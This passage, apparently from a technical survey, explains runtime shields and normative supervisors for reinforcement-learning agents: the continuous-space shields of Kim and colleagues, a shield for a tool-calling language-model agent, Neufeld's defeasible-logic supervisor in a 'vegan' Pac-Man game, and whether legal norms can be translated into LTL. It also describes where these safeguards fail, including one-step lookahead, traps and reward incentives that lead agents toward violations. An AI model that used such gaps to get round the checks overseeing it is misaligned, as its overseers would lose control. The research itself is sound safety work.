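In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025) write the rules directly as inequalities between real numbers, using an extension of LTL called LTL modulo theories. For a robot at position $x$ on a line that ends at 0, the rule for a move $a$ could be $G(x+a\ge 0)$. The shield can then choose any real number for $a$, including the safe value closest to the agent's proposed move.

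Without a finite list of states, the designers can't check each one for an allowed action. At every $x\ge 0$, the robot on the line can obey the rule by staying put. If a second rule requires it to move at least half a metre left at every step, it can't obey both at $x=0.2$. A test might never put the robot in that position. Kim and colleagues therefore check before deployment that the rules are realisable, meaning that for every possible observation and every state of the shield's memory, some action satisfies all the rules. They call a shield that passes this check a proper shield.

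For LTL modulo theories in general, no program can always complete such a check, because formulas can refer to earlier values of a variable, as in "the position equals the previous position plus the previous move", and these references can require unlimited memory. Kim and colleagues avoid them by referring to the next step instead. The line has a finite number of regions, and for each region the formula specifies that if $x+a$ lies in it now, the robot will be in it at the next step. If the current values and the action fully determine the next values of the variables in the rule, the check always finishes with a yes or no.

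They tested the shield on a simulated robot that finds its way without a map. The robot measures the distance to obstacles in 23 directions with lidar, a laser sensor, and chooses how far to turn and how far to drive. For example, the collision rules forbid a right turn if certain readings are too low. They also limit how far the robot can drive forward. The rules cover only one step ahead. That is enough for a robot that can stay where it is at the next step, but a car that needs fifty metres to brake would need more elaborate rules.

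With the collision rules alone, the robot often moved back and forth in front of an obstacle until time ran out. Kim and colleagues added a rule against repeating an action at the same place within a certain number of steps, treating similar positions and actions as the same. This rule could leave the robot with no allowed action, which happened in 336 of 500 test episodes with 3 categories of action and a memory of 100 steps. With 30 categories and the same memory, it never happened in 500 episodes, but the formal check showed that it still could, because the robot could use up all 30 categories in one place within 100 steps. The researchers used a combination of category count and memory length that passed the check.

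The table shows the percentage of episodes in which the robot reached its target, followed by the percentage in which it collided. Each figure is based on five sets of 100 episodes.

| Agent | No shield | Collision rules | Loop rule added | Closest safe action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 87; 3 | 87; 0 | 90; 0 | 92; 0 |
| Partly trained | 85; 4 | 85; 0 | 87; 0 | 87; 0 |
| Fully trained, but without lidar | 22; 78 | 40; 0 | 47; 1 | 69; 1 |

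In the last row, the agent received no lidar readings but the shield still did. Choosing the safe action closest to the agent's own helped this agent most, probably because the shield had to correct it so often.

The 1 per cent collision rate in that row shows the limits of the guarantee. The guarantee is that the shield can always find an action that satisfies the formula. But the formula concerns lidar readings, and an obstacle that falls between two beams doesn't appear in them. Kim and colleagues say more sensors would prevent these collisions. In a second experiment, four simulated agents crossed an open space with full information about one another's positions. The shield reduced the collision rate from between 35 and 49 per cent to zero.

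The check can also be stricter than necessary, because it requires a safe action even in states the shielded robot can never reach. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) found that calling a continuous-space shield at every step of a simpler navigation task made the agent 31 to 40 times slower, although the shield changed only 5 to 11 per cent of the actions. They therefore prove in advance where the trained network already behaves safely and switch the shield on only elsewhere. The proof covers only that particular network, so it would have to be repeated after further training.

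### A finite model made from the rules themselves

A language model that books business trips by calling software tools has no map or equations of motion to build a shield from. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) instead builds a finite model from the company's travel rules, after another language model translates them into LTL. This finite model is a game graph in which the agent picks a tool call and the environment picks its result. Each point in the graph records what the agent still has to do or avoid, such as checking the distance before booking, or not booking a flight if the distance is under 500 kilometres. A separate solver checks details such as the ticket class, which can take too many values to fit in the graph. The shield blocks calls that would make compliance impossible and suggests a useful next one. On two sets of office and retail tasks, the share of tasks that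 the commercial model Haiku 4.5 completed correctly in all five attempts rose from 64 to 72 per cent on one set and from 23 to 26 per cent on the other. With Llama 3.1, a smaller open model, the share rose from 0 to 76 per cent on a set of banking tasks. The evidence that the whole system works is empirical, because nobody has proved that the rules are translated correctly, and a language model also has to convert the task description and any free-text results into the graph's labels.

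## Vegan Pac-Man: a supervisor that reasons with defeasible norms

The normative supervisor relies on very little knowledge of where actions can lead, less than any shield described so far. Neufeld and colleagues tested it in 2021 on the arcade game Pac-Man with one added norm, "Pac-Man must not eat ghosts".

### The game and the norm

Pac-Man moves through a maze of 20 by 11 cells. The maze holds 97 food pellets and two ghosts, one blue and one orange, which wander at random. Eating a food pellet adds 10 points to the score, and every step subtracts 1. Pac-Man wins the game by eating the last food pellet, which adds 500 points, and loses it by running into a ghost, which subtracts 500. Eating one of the two power pellets makes the ghosts "scared", and Pac-Man can then eat them for 200 points each.

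With two power pellets and two ghosts, Pac-Man can eat up to four ghosts in a game, for 800 points. The highest possible score is 2,170 points, or 1,370 without eating any ghosts, so an agent that learns from the score alone has an incentive to eat them. Noothigattu and others introduced this "vegan" version in 2019 and trained an agent to obey the norm. Neufeld and colleagues instead trained their agent without the norm and added the supervisor afterwards.

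The agent uses Q-learning, but it calculates each estimate as a weighted sum of features, such as the distance to a ghost, instead of looking it up in a table. The researchers trained two policies. The "hungry" one learned to eat scared ghosts. The training for the "safe" one did not distinguish scared ghosts from ordinary ones, so that policy learned to avoid both.

### A logic in which rules can lose

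The supervisor uses defeasible deontic logic (DDL), in a version that Guido Governatori and others set out in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012). They built on defeasible logic because it is efficient. The time a prover needs grows only linearly with the size of the theory. A theory in DDL has five ingredients:

- Facts, such as "the ghost is scared".
- Strict rules, written →, whose conclusion always follows from their conditions.
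- Defeasible rules, written ⇒, whose conclusion follows unless something speaks against it.
- Defeaters, written ⇝, which can block a conclusion but never establish one.
- A priority relation, written >, which determines the stronger of two conflicting rules.

Rules with the subscript C are constitutive and yield facts, while those with the subscript O are regulative and yield obligations. A prohibition on eating is an obligation not to eat, $O(\neg\text{eat})$. Defeaters express strong permissions.

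To prove by defeasible reasoning that $p$ is obligatory, the prover works in three steps:

1. It finds a strict or defeasible rule for $O(p)$ whose conditions all hold.
2. It collects every rule that speaks for the opposite, including defeaters.
3. It rebuts each of these, either because the conditions of the opposing rule do not all hold or because a stronger rule for $p$ applies.

Suppose the norm against eating ghosts has a defeater that permits Pac-Man to eat more ghosts once it has eaten one. At the start of the game, the defeater's condition doesn't hold, so eating ghosts is forbidden. After Pac-Man eats the first ghost, the defeater applies and no stronger rule overrides it, so the supervisor can no longer prove the prohibition. Eating ghosts doesn't become obligatory, because a defeater can't establish a conclusion. To oblige Pac-Man to eat ghosts, the designers would need a defeasible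 rule that requires it and has priority over the prohibition.

### From "do not eat" to "do not go north"

The agent can go north, south, east or west, or stop. "Eat" is not on the list, so the designers have to supply the connection. Suppose Pac-Man is in cell (2,3) and a scared ghost is in cell (2,4), directly to the north. Three rules matter:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\textit{vegan}:\quad & \Rightarrow_O \neg\text{eat}\\
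\textit{rangeNorth}:\quad & \text{pacman}_{2,3},\ \text{ghost}_{2,4}\ \rightarrow_C\ \text{inNorthRange}\\
\textit{strategyNorth}:\quad & \text{scared},\ \text{inNorthRange},\ O(\neg\text{eat})\ \Rightarrow_O\ \neg\text{North}
\end{aligned}
$$

The third rule encodes the constitutive norm that moving north counts as eating the ghost when a scared ghost is within range. If eating is forbidden and moving north counts as eating, then moving north is forbidden. The proof runs as follows:

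1. The rule *vegan* has no conditions, so it always applies. No rule supports eating, so there is nothing to rebut, and $O(\neg\text{eat})$ holds.
2. Both positions are facts, so *rangeNorth* yields inNorthRange.
3. The ghost is scared, so all three conditions of *strategyNorth* hold. No rule supports an obligation to go north. Therefore $O(\neg\text{North})$ holds, and going north is forbidden.

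Nobody knows where the ghost will go next, so Neufeld and colleagues count an action as eating if it could reasonably lead to eating, which means the ghost is in the cell Pac-Man would occupy or right next to that cell. In this state, stopping is forbidden too, because the ghost could move onto Pac-Man. The cells to the east, south and west are each two steps from the ghost, so those moves are allowed wherever there is no wall.

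If the ghost were not scared, *strategyNorth* wouldn't apply, and the supervisor would let Pac-Man walk into the ghost and lose the game, because keeping Pac-Man alive is left to the policy.

This encoding works for prohibitions but can fail for obligations. Suppose Pac-Man had to eat a ghost and could do so by going north or east. A rule that turned "eating is obligatory" into "north is obligatory" would also make east obligatory, and Pac-Man can't do both. In the 2023 dissertation, Neufeld solves this with a second method. For each possible action, it assumes the agent has taken that action and checks whether any obligation remains unfulfilled. This method runs the prover once per possible action, while the original runs it once per step as long as some action complies.

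### The loop

At every step, the agent passes the supervisor the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether the ghosts are scared, and the possible actions. A translator turns these into facts and adds the norms. It writes only the range rules that fit the current positions, because a rule for every pair of cells would slow the prover down. SPINdle, a theorem prover for DDL, then derives the conclusions. A filter removes each action that SPINdle has proved forbidden, and the policy picks the remaining action with the highest estimate.

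Neufeld and colleagues show that the filter returns either a set of actions that violate no norm or an empty set. Designers can change the norms without retraining the agent, because the norms are separate from the policy.

### Six tests of 100 games

The 2021 paper reports two tests without the supervisor and four with it. In the "vegetarian" game, Pac-Man may eat the orange ghost but not the blue one. The last test adds a norm that keeps Pac-Man away from dangerous places.

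| Policy and norms | Games won | Average score (highest) | Blue ghosts per game | Orange ghosts per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, no supervisor | 88% | 1189.4 (1526) | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Hungry, no supervisor | 87% | 1503.5 (2133) | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Safe, vegan | 89% | 1193.39 (1526) | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Hungry, vegan | 92% | 1211.67 (1350) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hungry, vegetarian | 94% | 1413.8 (1742) | 0.01 | 0.79 |
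| Hungry, vegetarian with danger norm | 87% | 1336.2 (1747) | 0.00 | 0.88 |

The hungry policy scored 292 fewer points per game with the supervisor. The 1.7 ghosts per game that it no longer ate had been worth 340 points. The drop was smaller than that mostly because the agent won five more games in 100, and each win was worth 1,000 points more than a loss, though a gain that small could be luck. The supervised agent earned 88 per cent of the 1,370 points possible under its rules, a larger share than the unsupervised agent's 69 per cent of 2,170.

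The safe policy hardly changed, because it rarely ate ghosts anyway.

### Why Pac-Man still ate ghosts

The hungry vegan agent did not keep its perfect record in later tests. In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) trained the agent for 250 games instead of 100 and tested eight sets of norms. The table gives the hungry policy's results, each over 1,000 games. The eighth set contains a contrary-to-duty obligation, which they demonstrated on a single state.

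| Norms | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts per game | Orange ghosts per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1607.6 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Vegan | 90.7% | 1209.86 | 0.023 | 0.02 |
| Vegan until the first ghost | 91.4% | 1231.7 | 0.048 | 0.049 |
| Vegan, then the same colour allowed | 90.6% | 1215.83 | 0.025 | 0.043 |
| Vegetarian | 89.3% | 1343.8 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Vegetarian with danger norm | 90.1% | 1361.06 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
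| Vegan, power pellets off limits | 13.9% | 28.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Vegan, areas around power pellets off limits | 0% | −174.95 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The vegan agent ate 43 ghosts in 1,000 games. The supervisor saves a report of the state whenever no action complies with the norms, and these reports showed that Pac-Man had been trapped. Pac-Man was nearly always in a corridor or a corner with a scared ghost on either side, and once in a dead end with a ghost blocking the only way out. Neufeld and colleagues prove that no other kind of trap exists in this game, because two ghosts can't block three or more open paths.

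Two sets of norms change after a violation. In one, Pac-Man may eat any ghost after eating its first. It broke the norm 55 times and ate 97 ghosts. In the other, it may then eat only ghosts of the same colour as the first. It broke that norm 57 times and ate 68 ghosts. The researchers think the extra rewards encouraged the agent to seek out situations where it would have to eat a ghost, and they suggest withholding rewards that come from violations. This is a reasonable precaution, but the increase from 43 violations to 55 or 57 could also be due to chance.

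### Choosing the lesser evil

A trapped Pac-Man still has to do something. The supervisor takes each possible action $a$ in turn, adds $O(a)$ to the theory as a fact, and runs the prover again. Facts beat defeasible rules, so every applicable norm against $a$ now counts as defeated. The supervisor reads the prover's log and computes

$$\text{score}(a)=\#\text{applied}-\#\text{defeated}$$

The supervisor ignores rules whose conditions don't hold. It passes the highest-scoring action to the policy, and if several actions tie, the policy chooses among them. This took 46 milliseconds on average, compared with about 1 millisecond for an ordinary step.

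One of the saved reports describes a scared ghost directly to the east of Pac-Man and another round the corner to the northwest. Pac-Man can go east, go west or stop, and all three get the same score because each counts as eating a ghost. Neufeld and colleagues then added a contrary-to-duty obligation that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must do so while standing still. Going east or west now breaks two norms and stopping breaks only one, so the supervisor recommends stopping.

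A principle of the seventh-century Indian philosopher Kumārila inspired the score. Writing about conflicting commands in the Vedas, he preferred the norm that conflicts with the fewest others. Counting in this way treats all norms as equally serious. If nothing else differs, a delivery robot would therefore knock someone over, which breaks one norm, rather than stop on a cycle path with its alarm sounding, which breaks two.

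The count also lets fulfilled norms make up for broken ones. An action scores 1 if it fulfils three norms and breaks two, but −1 if it fulfils none and breaks one. The score depends on how the designers write the norms, since splitting one norm into two doubles its weight. Neufeld acknowledges in the dissertation that there is no general proof that the highest-scoring action has the fewest violations. The second method has such a proof because it counts unfulfilled obligations directly, but it too gives every violation the same weight.

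Designers can use the dependence on wording to their advantage. In an "unfair" version of the vegan game, Neufeld included two copies of the prohibition on eating the blue ghost. Over 1,000 games, Pac-Man ate 2 blue ghosts and 34 orange ones, compared with 23 and 20 before. It ate both blue ghosts in dead ends, where there was no orange ghost to eat instead. Duplicating a norm works for two ghosts, but it would be awkward for a real body of norms. Someone would have to decide how many copies of "do not injure people" to write, and enough trivial violations would still outweigh any number they chose.

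Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, deal with the seriousness of violations more directly. They replaced DDL with answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver looks for the best solution to a set of constraints. Each norm gets a weight and a level. The solver first minimises the total weight of violations at the highest level and considers lower levels only to break ties, so no number of lower-level violations can outweigh a higher-level one. In one of their tests, protecting the blue ghost had the highest level, and Pac-Man ate 2 blue ghosts and 43 orange ones in 1,000 games.

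Their version was also faster, averaging 6.7 seconds in the vegan game to the original supervisor's 10.1. Pac-Man ate 31 ghosts in 1,000 vegan games under their version and 43 under the original, a difference that may be due to chance. For the vegetarian game, they compare their rate of 0.001 blue ghosts per game with the original's 0.01, but the 0.01 comes from a single ghost in the early 100-game test. In the later 1,000 games, Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts under the original supervisor.

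### Looking one step ahead

The supervisor intervenes only when the next action could break a norm, so it would let Pac-Man enter a corridor between two scared ghosts. Once the ghosts close in, Pac-Man can no longer avoid eating one. A shield computed in advance by solving a game, like the one for the water tank, would look for such traps before the agent starts, but computing it would require a model of how the ghosts move.

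Neufeld and colleagues instead looked for the traps after the event and blocked them by hand. In the first vegetarian test, Pac-Man ate one blue ghost in 100 games, when the two entered a power pellet's cell at the same moment. The ghost wasn't scared when Pac-Man chose its move, so no rule forbade the move. The game then made the ghost scared before resolving the collision. A log of violations includes only the kinds that the norms already describe, and according to the dissertation, the supervisor saved no report of this incident because it had recognised no violation.

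The researchers marked four places in the maze as dangerous and added a norm against entering them when a ghost is near:

$$\textit{danger}:\quad \Rightarrow_O \neg\text{enterDanger}$$

Further rules specify which move from which cell counts as entering danger. Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts in 100 games with this norm, but it had eaten only one without it, so the test is weak evidence that the norm helped. In the later tests of 1,000 games, Pac-Man ate none with or without the norm. Neufeld and colleagues think this was because the better-trained agent had less reason to go near the danger spots, one of which, the dead end, contains no food. They still recommend such norms where even a rare violation is unacceptable, but they concede that suitable ones may not always be possible to write and that a way of planning ahead would be desirable.

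Hand-written restrictions on where Pac-Man may go can also make it lose many more games. The surest way to avoid eating ghosts is never to scare them, so the researchers tried forbidding Pac-Man to enter the cells with power pellets. It can win without entering those cells, but it won only 13.9 per cent of games. One cause was that the forbidden cells acted as walls and created new dead ends, where Pac-Man let a ghost kill it rather than break the norm. The other was that the policy had learned in a maze without forbidden cells. When the supervisor removed the move the policy ranked highest, the next was sometimes to stop, and Pac-Man could stand in front of a forbidden cell until a ghost arrived. When the researchers closed off whole areas of 3 by 4 cells, some of the food was out of reach, and Pac-Man lost every game.

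Enforcing the plain vegan norm can also reduce the agent's wins when it has little room to move. In a miniature maze with one ghost, Neufeld found that the supervisor prevented all violations but cut the share of games won from 68.5 to 46.6 per cent. The dissertation illustrates the underlying problem with a self-driving car that plans a route along a private road. The supervisor stops the car at the entrance, although a planner that took the norm into account would have chosen a different route from the start. If the road leading there is one-way, the car must either trespass or reverse illegally. One remedy is to use the supervisor during training, as Neufeld did in 2022, so that the policy itself learns to avoid violations.

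### Explaining a blocked action

The short proof above, with the facts and rules it used, explains why Pac-Man may not go north. A proof can also trace a prohibition back to a more abstract value. In another version of the game, Neufeld replaced the vegan norm with a duty to be benevolent. Under two constitutive norms, eating a ghost counts as eating a person, and eating a person is not benevolent. Pac-Man has to behave exactly as before, but the reason for not going north is now benevolence. When something goes wrong, an engineer can feed the saved state back into the supervisor and see which rules applied.

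These proofs explain only the filter. They don't explain why the policy preferred east to west, which depends on learned weights.

A shield is harder to question, because it is usually a large table of states and allowed actions. *Towards Responsible AI* calls it "a sort of black box" from the user's point of view, and suggests using a language model to explain its decisions or condensing the table into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer. The thesis warns that a more understandable shield may have to block more actions than necessary.

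Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, presented a version of the decision-tree idea at the NeurIPS conference. A single tree for a whole shield tends to be too large to read, so they split the explanation into three levels. Suppose a car wants to keep its speed, and the shield blocks this because of an obstacle ahead:

1. The first tree sorts states into safe, critical, dangerous and unsafe. The car's state is critical because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away. In a critical state, some actions are acceptable and others are too risky.
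2. A second tree shows which actions are allowed in states like this one. Here it is only braking, because the distance is less than 5 metres.
3. A third tree shows what could happen if the car kept its speed. It would move from position 3 to position 5, with the obstacle at position 7, and then even braking could not prevent a collision.

The first tree sorts every state exactly as the shield's own risk calculation does, so the explanation doesn't make the shield stricter. The largest shield in the tests, for a car that can change speed on a three-lane motorway, had 232,216 table entries. A single tree for it had 555 nodes. When the explanation was split up, the first tree had 57 nodes and the second-level trees averaged about 45. A user follows only one path through each tree.

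The third level covers what happens several steps later, which the supervisor's proofs cannot. However, the trees contain only distances, speeds and probabilities, with no counterpart to benevolence. They also work best when a person supplies useful measurements, such as the distance to the nearest hole in a frozen lake.

Rieder and colleagues used only the number of nodes to measure how understandable their explanations are, and left a user study to future work. The Pac-Man experiments also did not test whether people understand the supervisor's proofs.

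## The merchant game: translating norms into temporal logic

The normative supervisor has to run a theorem prover at every step, and it looks only one step ahead. An ordinary shield could enforce the norms without either drawback if a program could translate them into LTL and the designers had a model of the environment. Logicians disagree about whether such a translation is possible, partly because they mean different things by "translation".

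### A paradox in a privacy law

The best-known case against translation comes from Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*. He invented a privacy act, based on Australian law, with three sections:

1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before looking at it excuses the collection.
3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they have permission to collect personal information.

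A company without a court order collects personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying it excuses the illegal collection of personal information. But the company never had permission to collect personal information, so collecting the medical information was also illegal, and nothing excuses that. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, and they all agreed.

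Let $A$ mean that the company collects personal information and $D$ that it collects medical information. Governatori translated "$A$ is forbidden" as $G\neg A$, or "$A$ never happens". Deontic logic usually defines a permission as the absence of a prohibition, so "$A$ is permitted" became $\neg G\neg A$. In LTL this is equivalent to $FA$, "$A$ eventually happens". Section 3 then turned into two formulas:

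$$G\neg A\rightarrow G\neg D,\qquad FA\rightarrow FD$$

For section 2, he defined an operator that accepts a violation if the compensation follows. The company broke the law, but its behaviour satisfies the whole translation. Because the company collected personal information, $FA$ is true, and the translation treats the illegal collection as proof of permission. This supposed permission then extends to medical information.

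Neufeld's dissertation mentions another objection to reading "obligatory" as "always true". If "you must stop at red lights" meant "you always stop at red lights", a driver who ran one would create a contradiction. In classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction, including that the driver may do anything.

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied that the privacy example only shows that "permitted" doesn't mean "will eventually happen". A court order allows the police to collect data but doesn't predict that they will. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2018), in *Norm Specification and Verification in Multi-Agent Systems*, repeated the argument in a longer survey. Their own formulas contain no obligations or permissions, and only sort possible courses of events by whether they comply with the law. With $C$ for a court order and $B$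 for destroying the personal information, the formulas are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{fully compliant:}\quad & G\big(C\vee(\neg A\wedge\neg D)\big)\\
\text{weakly compliant:}\quad & F(\neg C\wedge A)\wedge G\big((\neg C\wedge A)\rightarrow FB\big)\wedge G(\neg C\rightarrow\neg D)\\
\text{violating:}\quad & F\big(\neg C\wedge(D\vee(A\wedge\neg FB))\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

In the weakly compliant case, someone illegally collects personal information at least once, destroys the data afterwards each time, and never collects medical information without an order. Every possible course of events satisfies exactly one of the three formulas. The company's behaviour satisfies the last one, because it collected medical information without an order.

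As written here, the duty to destroy the data is a liveness property, which an ordinary shield can't enforce. But Alechina and colleagues point out that a real law would set a time limit.

Governatori had anticipated this kind of reply. He conceded that one could describe the compliant paths in LTL, but called doing so "useless" because people would have to work out which norms apply, and which paths break them, before they could write the formulas. He added that checking a system against formulas derived from its own compliant paths would always give a positive result.

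The objection about checking matters little for a shield, because the agent's behaviour played no part in writing the formulas that the shield applies to it. The objection about human effort is more serious. A person can work through three sections of an imaginary act in a few minutes, but a whole traffic code would take much longer, and people would make mistakes.

### Why no formula can mean "obligatory"

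In *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni (2022) distinguish explicit from implicit representations of norms in LTL. An explicit representation is a formula that stands for "$p$ is obligatory when $q$", while an implicit one describes the paths on which the agent never violates the norm. They prove that an explicit representation is impossible and give an algorithm for finding implicit ones.

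Consider a driver who stops at every red light. The proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose some LTL formula $\varphi$ stands for "you must stop at red lights", and a path satisfies $\varphi$ exactly when it complies with that norm.
2. The driver's path complies, so it satisfies $\varphi$.
3. The negation $\neg\varphi$ should stand for "you need not stop at red lights". This is a permission, and nobody can violate a permission, so the driver's path complies with it as well.
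4. The path therefore satisfies $\neg\varphi$ too. But no path can satisfy both a formula and its negation, so $\varphi$ can't exist.

Compliance is thus different from truth. A driver who stops complies with both "you must stop" and "you need not stop", even though the two can't both be true.

The proof assumes that the agent can obey at least one obligation, which is hard to dispute. It also assumes that satisfying a formula amounts to complying with a norm, and that this still holds when both are negated. The proof depends mostly on this assumption about negation, which Alechina and colleagues don't make. The negation of their formula for fully compliant behaviour describes behaviour that breaks the law at some point, and they never use it to express a permission. So the proof rules out translations of the kind Governatori tried, but not theirs.

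The proof also works for any other logic in which every path satisfies either a formula or its negation, but not both, so replacing LTL with a richer temporal logic of that kind would not help.

### Testing every possible state

Neufeld and colleagues call a formula that describes exactly the compliant paths a compliance specification. For the single obligation "$p$ is obligatory when $q$", it is

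$$G(q\rightarrow p)$$

With $q$ for a red light and $p$ for standing still, this means that whenever the light is red, the car is standing still.

LTL has no construct for exceptions, so they have to be written into the formula as conditions. If $p$ is obligatory except when $r$ holds, the formula becomes $G(\neg r\rightarrow p)$. If two obligations conflict, the weaker one gets the extra condition that the stronger one doesn't apply. Writing all these conditions by hand is the tedious work Governatori had in mind, so Neufeld and colleagues use the supervisor's theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic instead.

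The first algorithm goes through every possible set of state labels. For each set, it treats the labels in the set as true and all others as false, and uses the prover to determine which obligations hold. If the prover derives an obligation but can't show that the agent fulfils it, the algorithm adds the set to a list of bad states. The resulting LTL formula requires that the agent never enter a bad state.

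The dissertation gives an example with two norms: when a room is empty, the agent must save electricity, and having the lights off counts as saving electricity. The labels are "on" and "empty", which gives four sets to test. The obligation holds in the two sets where the room is empty, and the agent fulfils it in the one where the lights are off. The only bad state is therefore an empty room with the lights on:

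$$G\,\neg(\text{on}\wedge\text{empty})$$

The prover handles priorities, exceptions and constitutive norms before the translation into LTL, so the formula can be simple. Neufeld and colleagues prove that the formula describes exactly the compliant paths, as long as the norms refer only to labels or to things defined in terms of labels.

The paper's formula needs a small correction because it lists only the labels that are true in each bad state. Suppose entering a building is wrong unless the agent has authorisation. The only true label in the bad state is "enter", so the formula becomes $G\neg\text{enter}$, which also bans authorised entry. Including the false labels as well gives $G\neg(\text{enter}\wedge\neg\text{authorised})$, which bans only unauthorised entry.

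### Norms about actions

State labels describe the agent's situation but not the actions it takes there. Suppose the norm is to take the action "stop" at a red light. The prover can't derive "stop" from the labels, so the first algorithm counts every state with a red light as bad. It makes the opposite mistake with the norm "do not drink while driving". The label "driving" doesn't violate the norm on its own, so the algorithm doesn't count the state as bad, and nothing prevents the driver from drinking.

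A second algorithm therefore runs the prover again for each combination of label set and action, on the assumption that the agent takes that action.

- If the state was bad but the agent now fulfils every obligation, the algorithm removes the state from the list and makes the action mandatory there.
- If the state was fine but the agent now fails to fulfil some obligation, the algorithm prohibits the action there.

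As written, the algorithm records only the first suitable action it finds for a bad state. If stopping and turning right would both comply, the formula may allow only one of them.

The formulas can't mention actions, so the designers have to describe each action by what is true before and after it. For a state with labels $\Gamma$, a mandatory action and a prohibited action become

$$G\big(\Gamma\rightarrow(\text{before}\wedge X\,\text{after})\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad G\big(\Gamma\rightarrow\neg(\text{before}\wedge X\,\text{after})\big)$$

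If stopping means "driving now, not driving at the next step", the rule for red lights is $G(\text{red}\rightarrow(\text{driving}\wedge X\neg\text{driving}))$.

This only works if no two actions have the same description and each description covers everything the action can lead to. The dissertation gives an example where both conditions fail. A driver must sound the horn when an oncoming car swerves into her lane. The designers might describe sounding the horn as "the other car is swerving now, but not at the next step". If the other driver ignores the horn and keeps swerving, this description wrongly implies that she didn't sound it. If the other driver straightens out without hearing a horn, it wrongly implies that she did.

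The problem comes from using formulas that refer only to states. The water tank formula included the actions "open" and "close", and its shield took both actions and labels as input. Such a shield could avoid the error, though the algorithms would need changes to produce suitable formulas. Neufeld notes that other methods for learning under LTL constraints would also need changes.

### The cost of the translation

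With $n$ labels there are $2^n$ sets to test. The merchant game described below has 29 labels, which gives about 537 million sets, and each set needs one prover run for the state and one for each action. In practice, the algorithms can ignore labels that are irrelevant to the norms, so if three labels remain, there are only eight sets to test.

The designers compute the shield once, before training, whereas the supervisor runs its prover for as long as the agent acts. But if the designers change a norm, they have to run both algorithms again and compute a new shield, while the supervisor can apply the new norm at the next step.

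### A merchant in the forest

Neufeld and colleagues built a small game to test the translation. A merchant travels through a forest to a market. On the way, it can cut wood from trees, break ore out of rocks, and pick up both. It earns points for each of these actions and again for the goods it delivers. Bandits attack in dangerous areas. The merchant can fight them, hand over its goods, or try to escape, which always fails in the version they used. It can't step straight back into the cell it just left, so it has to keep moving.

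Neufeld and colleagues ran the supervisor in these tests but not a shield, because the shield-building tool Tempest was still under development. Instead, they manually picked the best path that satisfied each formula. The comparison therefore shows which paths the formulas allow, but not how a shield would affect learning.

In one version, the merchant has to be environmentally friendly. Deforestation counts as unfriendly to the environment, and picking up wood counts as deforestation. There is an exception for a merchant that has no wood yet. The algorithms turn all this into a single formula:

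$$G\big((\text{at wood}\wedge\text{has wood})\rightarrow\neg(\text{at wood}\wedge X\,\text{at collected})\big)$$

The label "at collected" marks a cell where the merchant has just picked something up. The formula stops a merchant that already has wood from picking up more. On the best path that satisfies the formula, the merchant delivers exactly one piece of wood, as it did with the supervisor. It still cuts trees whose wood it can't take, because cutting earns points too.

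To save those trees, Neufeld and colleagues added a norm that cutting also counts as deforestation and a rule that permission to pick up wood implies permission to cut it. Making one permission depend on another had caused trouble in the privacy act, but it caused none here because the prover worked out the permissions before the translation. The merchant now cut down only one tree, again as it did with the supervisor.

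The formula for this version can still ban a harmless move. It defines cutting as being at a tree now and at wood at the next step. If wood were already lying in the cell next to a tree, walking from the tree to the wood would also count as cutting. A merchant that already had wood couldn't take that step, even if it meant to leave both alone. The map contained no such place, so the error didn't affect the results.

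The translation also loses the reasons behind a rule. An engineer reading the formulas would learn what the merchant may not do, but would find no mention of deforestation or the environment. Both would still appear in the supervisor's proofs.

### When a norm has already been broken

Contrary-to-duty obligations, such as the duty to murder gently if you murder at all, cause a deeper problem. A formula could require either of two kinds of compliance:

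- Full compliance means that the agent violates no obligation.
- Weak compliance allows the agent to violate an obligation if another one comes into force because of the violation and the agent complies with that.

Neufeld and colleagues prove two propositions. The first is that, under full compliance, deleting the duty to murder gently leaves the set of acceptable paths unchanged, because the agent never murders and so the duty never comes into force.

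Their other proposition, which mirrors the first, is that deleting the ban on murder makes no difference under weak compliance. An agent that never murders is acceptable with or without the ban. So is one that always murders gently, because obeying the duty to be gentle makes up for breaking the ban. An agent that murders brutally is unacceptable either way. The result requires that no other norm depends on the ban and that the duty to be gentle has no backup duty of its own.

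Whether weak compliance is good enough depends on the norm. The survey by Alechina and colleagues gives the example of a customer who must pay an invoice within 7 days, or else pay it with 5 per cent interest within 15 days. A customer who always pays late but includes the interest may be acceptable to the seller. Neufeld calls obligations like this one compensatory. Gentle murder, by contrast, is "sub-ideal". It is better than brutal murder, but the agent should still avoid murder whenever it can.

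Neufeld and colleagues tested a sub-ideal case with a pacifist merchant, which must stay out of dangerous areas but must negotiate with the bandits if it enters one. Handing over its goods counts as negotiating. The map has two dangerous areas. The merchant can't reach the market without crossing the first, but it can go around the second.

Under full compliance, the formula is equivalent to $G\neg\text{danger}$. For weak compliance, Neufeld and colleagues deleted the ban on dangerous areas, as the second proposition allows, and obtained

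$$G\big(\text{danger}\rightarrow(\neg\text{empty}\wedge X\,\text{empty})\big)$$

where "empty" means that the merchant has no goods. This is another imperfect description of an action. A merchant that met the bandits with nothing to give them would violate the formula, whatever it did next.

| Method | What the merchant does |
|---|---|
| Full compliance | Stays near home, because every way out leads through danger |
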